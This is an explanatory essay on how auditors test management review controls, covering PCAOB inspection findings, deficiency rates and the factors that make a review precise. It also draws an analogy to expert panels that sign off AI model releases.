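# Testing management review controls and the precision of expert safety sign-offs

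## What is a management review control, and why does a signature not show that it worked?

A management review control is a check in which a knowledgeable person examines figures, estimates or judgements and decides whether to accept them. For example, a chief financial officer (CFO) reads the quarterly estimate of how much customers will fail to pay, asks the credit team why it has fallen since spring, and signs the page. Companies rely on such reviews wherever a number depends on someone's judgement. Their auditors then have to work out whether the review would have caught a mistake, and the signed page helps them very little. Developers of AI models face a similar question when a panel of experts approves a model for release.

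The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) gives the example of a business with four similar branches. Each month, the controller (head accountant) of each branch compares spending on salaries, utilities, facilities and depreciation with last year's figures and with the forecast. The controller must investigate any difference above a threshold that the CFO set in advance. Auditors call such a rule the criteria for investigation. The controller then discusses the results with the CFO, who decides whether the accounts need correcting.

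Suppose one branch has recorded a month's wages twice. The increase should exceed the threshold, the controller should ask what caused it, and somebody should reverse the entry. The control is useful only because of these steps, and a signature, if there is one, comes after them.

### The duty to have controls and to test them

The branch review is part of the company's internal control over financial reporting. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes this as the controls meant to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules. These controls should address misstatements whether they come from bad arithmetic, a misapplied rule or fraud.

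Federal law has required public companies to keep adequate accounting controls since the 1970s. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, added a duty to report on whether those controls work. Management must state that it is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting and assess their effectiveness as of the end of each fiscal year. The company's auditor must then attest to and report on that assessment as part of the audit engagement. Congress later exempted smaller issuers and "emerging growth" companies (broadly, recent listings below a revenue limit) from the auditor's attestation, but not from management's assessment.

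The auditor of a larger company gives one opinion on the accounts and another on the controls, and the two can differ. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls, a company's controls can be seriously defective even when its accounts contain no serious error.

Seriousness depends on materiality, meaning the size or kind of error that would change the decision of someone relying on the information, such as an investor choosing whether to hold the shares. A company that earns a billion dollars can misplace a few thousand without misleading anybody. But if a senior manager stole that money, the auditor must treat the theft as an indicator of a material weakness, whatever the amount. A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or catch a material misstatement before the accounts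 are published. A single material weakness rules out the conclusion that internal control is effective. Its severity depends on the misstatements it could let through, even if it has let none through so far.

The auditor tests each important control for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control could meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether such people did run it that way. Either kind of failure could let the duplicated wages through. If the CFO had set the threshold at twice the monthly wage bill, even a conscientious controller would have no reason to investigate the extra entry, and the design would be at fault. If the threshold was sensible but the controller wrote "timing difference" beside the jump without opening the payroll file, the design would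 be sound but the operation would have failed. The controller could sign the review in both cases, so the signature doesn't show that the control worked.

The PCAOB asks for reasonable assurance, not perfection. It acknowledges in AS 2201 that people's judgement can lapse, that colleagues can collude and that managers can override controls. An individual control can fail occasionally and still be judged effective.

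### A control made of judgement and other people's data

Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, define these controls as "reviews of aggregated financial information or estimates by knowledgeable personnel", done to catch misstatements with an appropriate degree of precision. Precision here means how small an error the review would reliably catch, relative to the size of error that matters. Common examples are comparing actual spending with budget, comparing one period with the last, and checking whether an estimate is reasonable, such as whether a factory is still worth what the books record. One person, several people in turn, or a group in a meeting may perform the review. Auditors often call the reviewer the control owner.

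The reviewer works from aggregated information, and totals and summaries can hide errors. She also sees only what others have prepared. Fogarty and colleagues point out that a management review always requires information from inside the organisation, and that a single review usually depends on a series of activities with their own lower-level controls. If the payroll report leaves out a department, a branch controller who carefully compares the incomplete figure with the forecast may find only a small difference and see no problem. Auditors who test a review must therefore also test whether the information used in it was complete and accurate.

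An automated control that blocks payment of any invoice without a matching purchase order does the same thing every time, but a management review depends on the reviewer's judgment, which interests and moods can affect. Fogarty and colleagues describe a company under pressure to meet an earnings target, where the reviewer may discount bad news, lean on good news, or never look for contrary evidence. Many of the amounts under review are themselves subjective, so the auditor has to assess both the amount and the reviewer's judgment of it.

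### What checking a signature can establish

Auditors have four main procedures for testing a control. The PCAOB ranks them in AS 2201 by the evidence they ordinarily yield, and its general standard on evidence, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, sets out what each involves. From weakest to strongest:

1. Inquiry. The auditor asks people who know. Their answers can show how the reviewer understands the task, but inquiry alone never supports a conclusion that a control is effective.
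2. Observation. The auditor watches the review take place. This can show what the reviewer did on that occasion and no other, and people may behave differently when someone is watching.
3. Inspection. The auditor examines records and documents. These can show what information the reviewer had and what she wrote about it, and they are only as reliable as their source.
4. Reperformance. The auditor does the reviewer's work again independently and compares the results. This can show whether the differences that deserved attention got it.

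Checking for a signature is the most limited form of inspection, but it is a legitimate audit procedure. AS 1105 gives the inspection of records for evidence of authorisation as an example of a test of controls. Where a control consists of little more than permission, such as a rule that no payment leaves without the treasurer's approval, the signature is most of the evidence there is to find. But a review is meant to detect errors, and a reviewer can sign off without detecting the errors.

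In a 2013 alert, PCAOB staff wrote that verifying that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" about whether the control is effective. The alert explains existing requirements, chiefly the duty to test both design and operation, and like other staff alerts it does not make rules. In the three years before it, inspectors had frequently cited audit firms for testing these reviews too little.

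Evidence supports a claim more strongly the likelier it is when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that reviewers sign 99 of every 100 sound reviews and 97 of every 100 empty ones. An auditor who starts out 50 per cent confident that a review was sound should become about 50.5 per cent confident after finding a signature, but only 25 per cent confident after finding none. So it makes sense to look for signatures and to worry when one is missing, but finding one should provide almost no reassurance.

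The words "by itself" allow for other evidence in the audit file. In the branch example, the staff would have the auditor pick some months, obtain the information the controller used, trace how she followed up the large differences, and redo the analysis to see whether the same differences stand out. The auditor would also observe some of the meetings with the CFO or read summaries of them, and look at what the CFO received and what corrections followed. The auditor would then know a good deal about the control while relying very little on the signature.

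Under AS 2201, an auditor also may not infer that a control works from an absence of errors in the accounts, because there may have been none to catch that year. The auditor has to test the control directly.

Companies complain that asking for more evidence than a signature leads to excessive paperwork. Fogarty and colleagues held 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight more with the teams that audited them. The company staff said auditors seemed to want every detail of the data, the discussions and the reviewer's thinking on paper. Each new document raised questions that called for more documents, and the staff doubted that this improved the controls. The sample was small, an audit-profession body and a finance executives' foundation supported the research, and the researchers did not interview regulators or inspectors. Still, the complaint has some merit,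 because a reviewer can write up a page of reasoning after the fact, or copy last quarter's, almost as easily as she can sign. Documentation beyond the signature helps only to the extent that it lets someone else check the reviewer's work against the underlying information.

### From the accounts to a model release

An AI developer goes through a similar step before it opens a new model to users. A release sign-off is the recorded approval, by a named person or panel, for a model to be released or moved to wider use. The people who sign need not have run any tests themselves, and they rely on an evidence pack of test results, summaries and arguments supplied by others. Leading developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. The case for release may be presented as a safety case, a structured argument, backed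 by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The PCAOB wrote its standards for financial reporting, so applying them to a release sign-off is reasoning by analogy. The analogy is close in several respects. If "reasons not to release" replaces misstatements in the 2020 definition, a release sign-off fits rather well, because knowledgeable people review aggregated information and estimates to catch something that matters. They depend on data that others produced and selected. A launch date can put pressure on them, as an earnings target does on a finance chief. Under AS 2201, a control is deficient in operation if the person performing it lacks the authority to do so effectively, and an expert who can comment on a release but cannot hold it up is in much the same position.

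A release sign-off is more like the review of a difficult estimate, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades, than like the branch expense review, though it differs from both. The PCAOB staff warned that their branch expense example suits routine, predictable accounts, and that for complex or less predictable ones, a review based on comparisons with budgets may not be precise enough without other controls.

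One gap between financial reviews and AI safety sign-offs is how often they happen. Four branches reviewing monthly give an auditor 48 performances a year to choose from, and AS 2201 treats wider testing over a longer period as better evidence. A developer may make only a handful of major releases in a year, each of a different model with different abilities, so a careful approval in March is weak evidence that one in September was careful. Auditors also deal with rare controls, such as those over buying a company or writing down a factory. The staff still advise testing these controls directly, and note that an auditor can sometimes do so while examining the transaction itself. For AI, that suggests gathering evidence about every sign-off while it is under way, since there are too few to sample. Rarity also removes the second chance to catch an error. A monthly review that misses the doubled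 wages in May may find them in June, before the annual accounts come out. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot call back one whose files people have already downloaded.

The release panel also has no ledger to check against. In the expense review, the reviewer can compare the recorded amount with an expected one, and an auditor can trace both to payslips and bank payments. A dangerous ability that nobody tested for leaves no record, and the pack looks just as complete without it. Accounting estimates can also be hard to check, but time usually settles them, because customers pay or they don't, and next year the auditor can compare the estimate with the outcome. The absence of known harm after a release is much weaker evidence that the approval was sound. The approval may have been a poor one that nobody happened to exploit, or the harm may have gone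 unnoticed. Auditors likewise don't treat clean accounts as proof that a control worked.

Harm from a model is also harder to add up than accounting errors. Materiality in accounting isn't purely numerical, as the case of the thieving manager shows, but most errors are in dollars. An auditor can add the mistakes of four branches together, compare the total with profit, and judge whether the CFO's threshold was low enough. Safety frameworks tend to set thresholds by what a model can do, such as how far it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A reviewer has no common unit for adding a small worry about one to a small worry about the other. The people who would bear the harm differ too. Investors can read the accounts and sell their shares, but someone injured through misuse of a model may never have heard of the release or the panel that approved it.

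## What did inspectors find wrong with the testing of these reviews, and what did audit firms change?

After an audit firm issues its opinions, PCAOB inspectors choose some of its audits, read the files and interview the teams. The PCAOB's *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) gives their first broad account of how firms tested management reviews. It covers the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), BDO Seidman, Crowe Horwath, Grant Thornton and McGladrey.

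The inspectors looked at 309 audits in which the firm had given opinions on both the accounts and the controls. In 46 of them (15%), the firm issued its opinion on the controls without enough evidence. In another 50 (16%), inspectors found faults in the control work that did not undermine the opinion. The PCAOB thought these lesser faults were signs of weaknesses in some firms' quality control that the firms had to fix.

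In 39 of the 46 audits, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The two failures tend to go together because auditors who trust a company's controls check its figures less. Suppose an auditor would normally check 60 invoices but checks only 25 because the controls over sales seem sound. If she had no good reason to trust those controls, 25 invoices are too few, and her opinion on the accounts is unsupported as well.

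An inspection finding of this kind means that the auditor had not done enough work to know whether the company's accounts were right and its controls sound. The 15% figure is not an estimate for all audits, because inspectors choose many audits for their risk and usually read only the riskier parts. Results were worse in the 2011 inspections of the same firms, when about 22% of control opinions lacked support and inspectors found lesser faults in another 20% of the audits.

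### Meeting notes, missing thresholds and an error that got through

The PCAOB listed six widespread failures in these audits, including insufficient testing of management review controls. It did not count how many of the 46 audits had this fault, but wrote that it came up most often with allowances for loan losses, revenue, and reviews meant to make up for the failure of another control.

One audit team tested a review by reading the notes of the meetings where it took place. The team checked that the right people had attended and discussed certain account balances, but it did not find out how the company had produced the figures or what came out of the discussion. The notes were better evidence than a signature, but they could have looked the same whether the attendees examined the figures closely or only talked about them. The minutes of a panel that approves an AI model have the same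 weakness. They can show that the head of security attended and that the panel discussed cyber risk, but not whether anyone there would have noticed a wrong test result.

In another company, the CFO and the controller compared each business unit's results with the forecast, the budget and the previous year. Nobody had set a threshold above which managers had to document their response to a difference, so the auditors could not judge whether the CFO had followed up the right items. She could have asked about a 4% rise in one unit and ignored an 11% rise in another without breaking any rule. The PCAOB faulted audit firms for failing to understand and evaluate how managers chose items to investigate, or for failing to check whether managers had resolved them.

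Some teams only asked the reviewer about the review, or checked that she had acknowledged doing it. One team accepted management's explanations for differences without looking for other evidence. If a manager says travel costs rose because of a trade fair, an auditor can look for the hotel bills and the exhibitor's contract. Without that step, the auditor knows only that the reviewer received an answer, and a reviewer who accepts any plausible answer will catch few errors.

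In one case, an audit team found that some of a company's controls were deficient. It decided that other controls, known as compensating controls, partly made up for the deficiencies, so it rated the problem below a material weakness. A material weakness would have ruled out a favourable opinion on the controls. But one of the compensating controls had already missed an error larger than the team's own materiality threshold, and the team still concluded that it worked.

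An error that gets past a control is strong evidence that the control does not work, particularly when the error is large. Inspectors found a similar lapse in an audit where the firm's valuation specialist judged some of the company's asset values to be outside a reasonable range. The company made a significant correction, but the audit team did not evaluate the failure of the company's controls to catch the unsupported assumptions behind those values.

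The timing of the tests was also a problem. An opinion on controls applies to the end of the company's year, but some teams tested highly subjective controls three to six months earlier, then updated their results by asking, in general terms, whether anything had changed. In one audit, the team did nothing more than ask, even for controls where responsibility for review and approval had passed to someone else. The new reviewer might have had less competence or authority than the old one, and asking would probably not have revealed it.

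### Why audit teams relied on high-level reviews

The PCAOB's inspectors also looked for causes by analysing the findings, talking to audit teams and firm leaders, and reading the firms' manuals. Of the four potential causes they described, misuse of the "top-down" approach bears most directly on reviews. Under AS 2201, then called Auditing Standard No. 5, auditors begin with the overall risks to the company's reporting, work down to the accounts that matter and the ways each could go wrong, and then choose the controls to test. Some teams put too much weight on management reviews and other controls that find errors after the event, without considering whether those controls addressed the risks to individual accounts.

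A CFO's quarterly review of the balance sheet can miss errors, even though it seems to cover every account at once and testing it looks like much less work than testing 20 smaller controls. The PCAOB found audit teams that had not identified and tested controls over contract terms such as discounts and obligations after delivery. A company could record the full price of goods it had promised to discount, and its sales would still be in line with a forecast that contained the same mistake.

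Some teams had also cut back on learning how transactions moved through the company, relying instead on previous years' knowledge or asking whether anything significant had changed. An auditor who doesn't know where errors can enter the figures can't reliably judge whether a review at the end would catch them.

Staffing was another potential cause. From 2007 to 2010 some firms lost many of their junior and mid-level auditors, which left partners and managers with more work and less time to supervise. Training on the standard had shrunk since its introduction, and some firms gave their staff no direction or examples for evaluating a review's precision. The PCAOB suggested that firms' guidance tell auditors to ask whether the reviewer considered all the relevant information or only what supported the figure. The fourth potential cause was poor communication between auditors and their firms'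 information system specialists, which mattered because reviewers depend on reports from those systems.

The PCAOB wrote that the deficiencies generally came from individual teams failing to follow their firm's methods, which suggests that many firms had adequate instructions but did not supervise teams well enough. The firms were still responsible for the gaps in training and guidance, and a new manual alone would not have given partners more time to question junior staff's conclusions.

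### More documentation, and the objection to it

Firms have a strong incentive to respond to inspections because the PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control unless the firm addresses them to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months. EY, for instance, pointed to the 2012 report when inspectors again found problems in its audits. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Continuing Audit Deficiencies at Ernst & Young* quotes the firm as saying it was taking "substantial and specific steps" to improve its control audits.

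Fogarty and colleagues, who conducted interviews between April 2018 and October 2019, describe how such steps spread. After receiving an inspection comment about insufficient evidence, a firm builds a stricter requirement into its guidance, tools and training and applies it to every audit, inspected or not. Firms and individual auditors may also interpret a comment more strictly than the inspectors intended, to avoid similar comments on other audits. A comment on one audit can therefore work like a rule, though the PCAOB has not changed its standards.

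According to the interviews, auditors had concluded that they must document the precision of every significant judgement a reviewer made. If the company did not supply the paperwork, they felt they had to write it themselves, because someone might take a missing document to mean that the review had not happened. Files often described the reviewer's experience, which is relevant, and sometimes her degrees and school, which mostly aren't. Auditors added documents each year and seldom dropped any. Company staff were most frustrated when expectations changed after they had performed a control, because they then had to recreate the paperwork.

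The company staff believed that these additions had reached diminishing returns. Smaller companies felt the cost most, because hiring even a few extra people is a significant expense for them. Interviewees also complained that expectations varied between inspection teams, and that auditors spent a lot of time on large amounts that investors mostly ignored. Their usual example was writing down goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another business, because a write-down uses no cash.

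This objection was to the most recently added work, not to the whole system. Most interviewees thought the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had improved financial reporting, and many company staff said audits of controls had largely got better over time.

The interviewees' view that returns were diminishing may not be reliable. They know first-hand how much work the extra documentation takes, but they are poorly placed to judge its benefits. A controller sees the extra forms every quarter, but not the error that a more careful review would have caught, or the one that a colleague avoided because an auditor was going to ask about it. Fogarty and colleagues collected perceptions and did not measure whether reviews caught more errors as documentation grew.

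The objection is reasonable for some kinds of paperwork, and the inspectors' own examples from 2010 support it. The company whose CFO compared results without a threshold needed to set one. The team that passed a control that had missed a large error already had the evidence it needed but drew the wrong conclusion. More pages about attendance or qualifications would not have helped in either case. But the team that had only meeting notes would have benefited from a record of which differences the reviewer questioned, what answers she got and what evidence supported them.

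Academic research supports part of the companies' account. Fogarty and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Johnson, Keune and Winchel on how US auditors perceive inspections, which found that the PCAOB's expectations can make firms' practices excessively cautious. They also cite Aobdia (2018), who found that the effects of inspection findings spill over from one audit to others. These results are consistent with one comment changing many audits. The spillover could be good or bad, however, because useful corrections and needless forms both spread this way.

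Fogarty and colleagues also draw on a 2015 paper by Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous on audits of complex estimates. It found that auditors sometimes focus on the details of an estimate and give too little attention to the broader control environment and the judgement-based review itself. If so, additional audit work may go into the parts that are easiest to document. All three findings concern how auditors behave. They do not show whether companies' reviews became better at detecting errors, which would settle the argument about cost.

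### The same criticism a decade later

The firms' changes do not appear to have solved the problem. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) still described controls with a review element as the most common deficiency in audits of internal control. The staff also repeated, almost word for word, their 2013 warning about relying on sign-offs.

Inspectors repeatedly found that audit teams "did not evaluate the specific review procedures" that the control owner performed. One example involved a review of the assumptions a company makes, such as future interest rates or the chance of default, to value securities that have no ready market price. The audit team did not evaluate how the reviewer judged whether those assumptions were reasonable. She might have compared the default rate with recent losses on similar securities or only checked that it was close to last year's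 figure, and these procedures would catch very different errors.

Another example concerned an impairment analysis, which tests whether an asset is still worth what the books record. The company had projected its revenue growth and costs, and a reviewer had accepted the projections. The audit team again did not evaluate how she had judged them. It could usefully have tested whether she compared the projections with the forecasts the company used to run the business. Fogarty and colleagues report that some companies make this comparison. If a company budgets for 2% growth but assumes 8% when valuing a factory, it should explain the difference, and a reviewer who sees only the valuation may never notice it.

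A third team did not test whether the reviewer had considered if the company's estimation method followed the accounting rules. The reviewer could have checked the arithmetic and every assumption and still approved a figure that the rules did not allow.

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives the same three examples and says that most of its examples were common in both years. The three examples closely resemble the 2010 findings. Auditors knew that a review had taken place and had some record of it, but they had not found out what the reviewer did.

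The staff updates also give a rough measure of how common this problem is. When inspectors still believe there is a problem after discussing it with the firm, they send the firm a written notice called a comment form. Each year from 2021 to 2024, between 27% and 32% of the comment forms about control audits concerned the testing of controls with a review element, more than any other category. The 2024 figure was 29%. The problem therefore persisted, but these figures cannot show whether it is rarer than in 2010, because the share could stay steady while the number of findings fell, and the PCAOB published no equivalent share in its 2012 report.

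The PCAOB's follow-up work also casts doubt on whether the firms' changes were enough. In 2024 it decided whether firms had fixed the quality control problems in 101 earlier inspection reports. In about 34% of those cases, the firm had not satisfactorily fixed at least one problem, and the testing of controls was among the most common areas for these unfixed problems. The year before, the proportion was about 40% of 92 reports. In March 2025 the PCAOB published quality control criticisms from its 2020 inspection of EY that the firm had failed to address. *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* (Ho, 2025) reported that the same had happened with the 2018 and 2019 inspections.

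### Deficiency rates from 2020 to 2025

Newspapers usually quote the Part I.A deficiency rate, named after a section of the PCAOB's inspection reports. It is the percentage of inspected audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on the accounts, on the controls, or on both. The rate covers every kind of deficiency, from unchecked invoices to badly tested reviews. The staff updates give no separate rate for review controls, so finding one means counting cases in the individual reports. The rate also can't be compared directly with the 15% from 2010, which counted only unsupported opinions on controls.

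The combined rate for the Big Four was 12% in the 2020 inspections, 16% in 2021, and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, before falling to 20% in 2024. Firms told the PCAOB that remote work and the lack of in-person training for new staff early in the pandemic had caused the rise. They responded by having teams work together on site for part of the week, training junior staff more, strengthening the central offices that advise on audit quality, and increasing supervision. The PCAOB's staff credited these steps for the improvement in 2024. The steps address the thin staffing and weak training that the PCAOB described in 2012 more directly than additional forms would.

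The PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results in August 2026, and the combined rate had dropped to 8%. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* gives the number of deficient audits at each firm, and the table shows the Big Four total.

| Firm | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
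| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Big Four combined | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

EY's deficiency rate fell the most among the Big Four. Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections* reported that 25 of the 54 EY audits in the 2022 inspections were deficient. Three years later, three of 64 were. EY attributes the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI and redesigned work that lets teams concentrate on the areas needing the most judgement.

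Other people suspect that the inspectors became more lenient. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance produced the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at about 1 in 14,000. A standard comparison of the two proportions in the table gives odds of the same order, so chance is a poor explanation. But the calculation assumes the audits were picked at random, and Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* notes that inspectors select them largely by risk. If inspectors had chosen easier audits in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any audit getting better.

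The improvement in 2024 was mostly in audits that inspectors chose at random, where the Part I.A rate fell from 39% in 2023 to 19%. Among audits chosen for risk, it fell only from 40% to 37%. A similar split for the 2025 inspections would help to explain the latest fall. According to the blog post, the PCAOB published no staff analysis with the new results, although it had done so the year before.

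The post's main evidence of leniency is circumstantial. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to shrink its staff. A large law firm was telling audit firms that it was an unusually good time to challenge findings. The post also notes that the Big Four inspection reports all carried the same February date the previous year, whereas the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection of KPMG LLP* (2026) was dated 21 May and its *2025 Inspection of Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) was dated 22 July. A firm can contest a draft report before the board, and the author thinks that some firms may have done so and persuaded the board to remove findings. He concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

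The timing of EY's forecast counts against that account, at least for EY. Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reports that EY was already forecasting a deficiency rate below 10% on 1 October 2025, and the new board members took office in February 2026. A rate below 10% means at most six deficient audits out of 64, and the final report had three. If the forecast reflected what inspectors had already told EY, the new board could have removed at most three findings, and most of the fall from 18 had happened before it arrived.

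Two explanations remain. Either EY's audits improved or inspectors looked less hard during 2025, when the PCAOB was already under political pressure. Both could be partly true, and the drop at all six firms fits either one. Later restatements of company accounts may help to separate them, because a wave of restatements for the years that inspectors rated so highly would suggest that the inspectors had missed things. But restatements usually take time to appear, and a company with badly tested controls may, by luck, never need one.

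The new board has also announced that it plans to inspect a firm's overall system of quality control instead of looking at deficiencies in specific audits. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said that inspectors would evaluate whether governance, culture, risk assessment, monitoring and remediation consistently produce good audits. The PCAOB's published procedures for 2026 still cover portions of selected audits as well as the quality control system.

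There is a reasonable case for it, since the 2012 root causes were mostly problems with staffing, training and supervision that a single audit file doesn't reveal. The risk is that inspectors repeat the auditors' mistake. A firm's monitoring programme is a high-level review of its own audits, and in 2023 inspectors found deficiencies that internal reviews of the same audit areas had missed. They could tell because they had gone through the audit files themselves.

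## What makes a review precise, and what would that require of a model release sign-off?

To judge whether a review would catch a material error, an auditor has to work out how small an error it could catch. Much of the answer depends on how the company set up the review, so she can assess that before she looks at any month's work. The PCAOB staff alert *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013) lists six factors that can affect precision, the same six that appear in the staff's earlier guidance on auditing smaller companies, *Staff Views* (2009). Neither document gives weights or pass marks, so auditors have to judge how the factors combine.

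### The six factors

A review's precision depends partly on its objective. A reviewer whose task is to detect misstatements generally works more precisely than one who only has to identify and explain differences. Suppose a branch's electricity costs are 30% higher than last year, and the controller writes that prices went up. That explains the difference, but to rule out an error she would also have to check how much prices rose. If they rose by only 20%, a clerk may have entered an invoice twice.

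The 2009 guidance gives an example of a review with a limited objective. Each month, the CFO of a small video game developer reviews the bank reconciliations, in which a staff accountant compares the company's books with its bank statements. The CFO checks whether the accountant did them on time, what mismatches came up and whether the accountant resolved them. An auditor should not expect this review to be precise enough to detect misstatements by itself, because its purpose is to check that the accountant did the work. But if the auditor finds the review effective, she can do less testing of the reconciliations.

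The level of aggregation matters because a large total can hide an error. A $300,000 mistake is 15% of one branch's $2 million wage bill, but less than 0.4% of a company's $80 million total expenses. If one branch records $300,000 too much and another $300,000 too little, the errors cancel out in the company total. The PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the standard for comparisons that auditors make themselves, states that monthly figures generally work better than annual ones, and figures by location better than company-wide ones.

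Consistency of performance means doing the review routinely and in the same way. A controller who compares the figures every month learns what a normal January looks like. If she does it only when she has time, she will tend to skip the busy months, when mistakes are probably more common.

The staff call another factor "correlation to relevant assertions." An assertion is a claim management makes by publishing a figure, such as that customers' debts exist or that the company will collect the amount shown. A review can test one claim well and be useless for another. In the staff's example, a control that catches errors in the recorded amounts of customers' debts may not catch errors in the value of overdue ones. The invoices could all be genuine and the sums correct even if a third of the customers were bankrupt and unlikely to pay.

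Many reviews compare a figure with an expected one, so their precision also depends on how accurately the reviewer can predict the figure. A controller can predict the rent on a fixed lease almost to the dollar, but may not be able to predict the legal costs of an ongoing lawsuit to within a million dollars.

The last factor is the criteria for investigation, especially how the threshold compares with materiality. A controller who investigates only differences that are nearly large enough to mislead investors is more likely to miss a material error, because several smaller errors can add up to one.

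### The four branches with numbers

The PCAOB staff gave no dollar figures in their branch example, so the ones here are invented. Each branch has ten expense accounts, for a total of 40. Materiality for the company is $5 million. The CFO tells the controllers to investigate any account that differs from its forecast by $200,000 or more.

Even a threshold of 4% of materiality can let a material misstatement through. Each of the 40 accounts could be wrong by just under $200,000, a total of almost $8 million, without giving any controller a reason to investigate. If the CFO lowers the threshold to $100,000, the total that could go uninvestigated falls to about $4 million, which is below materiality.

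The $8 million is a worst case. It assumes that every account is wrong by almost the full threshold, that all the errors go in the same direction, and that no other control catches any of them. If the errors were independent, and each were equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 too high and $200,000 too low, they would partly cancel out, and the total would be less than $1.5 million in either direction about 95% of the time.

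So whether $200,000 is low enough depends on whether a single cause could make many accounts wrong in the same direction. Pressure to meet an earnings target could lead every branch to leave out costs. In the staff's example, all four branches' figures also come from the same IT system, and a fault in it could drop the last week of every month. Errors just under the threshold in only 26 of the 40 accounts would together exceed $5 million.

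The true figure could also be higher than $8 million, because the calculation assumes that the forecasts are accurate. Suppose a mild winter cuts a branch's heating costs to $300,000 below forecast, but a clerk enters $450,000 of invoices twice. The account is then only $150,000 above forecast, so the controller has no reason to investigate. The calculation also assumes that controllers compare totals for the year to date. If they look at each month separately, an error of $20,000 a month never comes near the threshold, though it adds up to $240,000 by December.

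Under AS 2305, an auditor who decides how large a difference to accept in their own comparison has to consider whether errors in that account could combine with errors elsewhere into an unacceptable total. By that reasoning, even $100,000 may be too high for the branches, because it leaves only $1 million for errors in sales, stock and everything else. The PCAOB has seen some auditors fail to decide what size of difference they would investigate, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures*.

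With a lower threshold, controllers spend more time investigating innocent differences. Suppose ordinary changes in business move each account around its forecast with a standard deviation of $80,000, so about two thirds of the differences are smaller than that. At a threshold of $200,000, the controllers would investigate an innocent difference about once every two months across all 40 accounts. At $100,000, they would investigate eight or nine a month, or about two for each branch. The extra work seems reasonable because it keeps the worst case below materiality.

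### Why budget comparisons fail for unpredictable accounts

The trade-off is much worse when the accounts are hard to predict, and no threshold can make up for poor forecasts. Suppose the standard deviation is $400,000 instead of $80,000. At a threshold of $100,000, about 32 of the 40 accounts would need investigating every month even if nobody had made a mistake, and the controllers would soon accept the first plausible explanation for each. The CFO could cut false alarms back to one every two months by raising the threshold to $1 million, but then up to $40 million of errors could pass.

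AS 2305 gives some guidance on which accounts are hard to predict. Relationships between figures are usually more predictable in a stable business than in a changing one. Income and expenses tend to be more predictable than balances, because they build up over a period while a balance is the amount on a single day. Managers' choices, such as repairing a machine instead of replacing it or putting off an advertising campaign until next year, also make figures less predictable.

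Auditors may not always judge precision well. *Auditors' Assessment and Incorporation of Expectation Precision in Evidential Analytical Procedures* (McDaniel and Simmons, 2007) reports an experiment on how auditors assess the precision of an expectation. Overall, the auditors considered both how predictable the account was and how detailed the information was. But when the account was less predictable, their assessments did not reflect the level of detail. They may have thought that detail could not make up for a poor forecast, which would be true for some accounts. However, detail also stops errors from cancelling each other out, and AS 2305 treats this as more important in complex and diversified businesses, where forecasting is often hard too.

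An expectation also has to come from a source other than the figure it tests. If the controller's forecast for December is the amount the branch has already recorded for that month, the two will always agree. The PCAOB calls this circular auditing. Its *Substantive Analytical Procedures* describes a rule it proposed in June 2024 against auditors basing their expectations on the company's own amount.

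Where forecasts are poor, companies need other controls besides the comparison. For a complicated income tax calculation, the PCAOB staff say a competent person with authority might review the whole calculation while other controls cover its key parts. Similarly, the Center for Audit Quality, the audit-profession body, suggested in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* that auditors of estimates look at whether the underlying data are reliable, whether qualified people prepared the estimate, whether someone reviewed the assumptions, and whether the company compares its earlier estimates with what happened later. A bank can do most of this for its loan losses without being able to predict the total.

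Adding a second vague review doesn't help much. Under AS 2201, a control can make up for a deficiency in another control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material. If the controller and then the CFO both compare legal costs with the same bad forecast, the second review makes the company no more likely to find the error.

### The rest of the design

Auditors need more than the six factors to judge whether a review is well designed. The PCAOB staff would also have them look at how the reviewer identifies, investigates and resolves differences, whether she has the competence and authority to do so, how often she performs the review, and what information she uses. The review also has to address the right risk.

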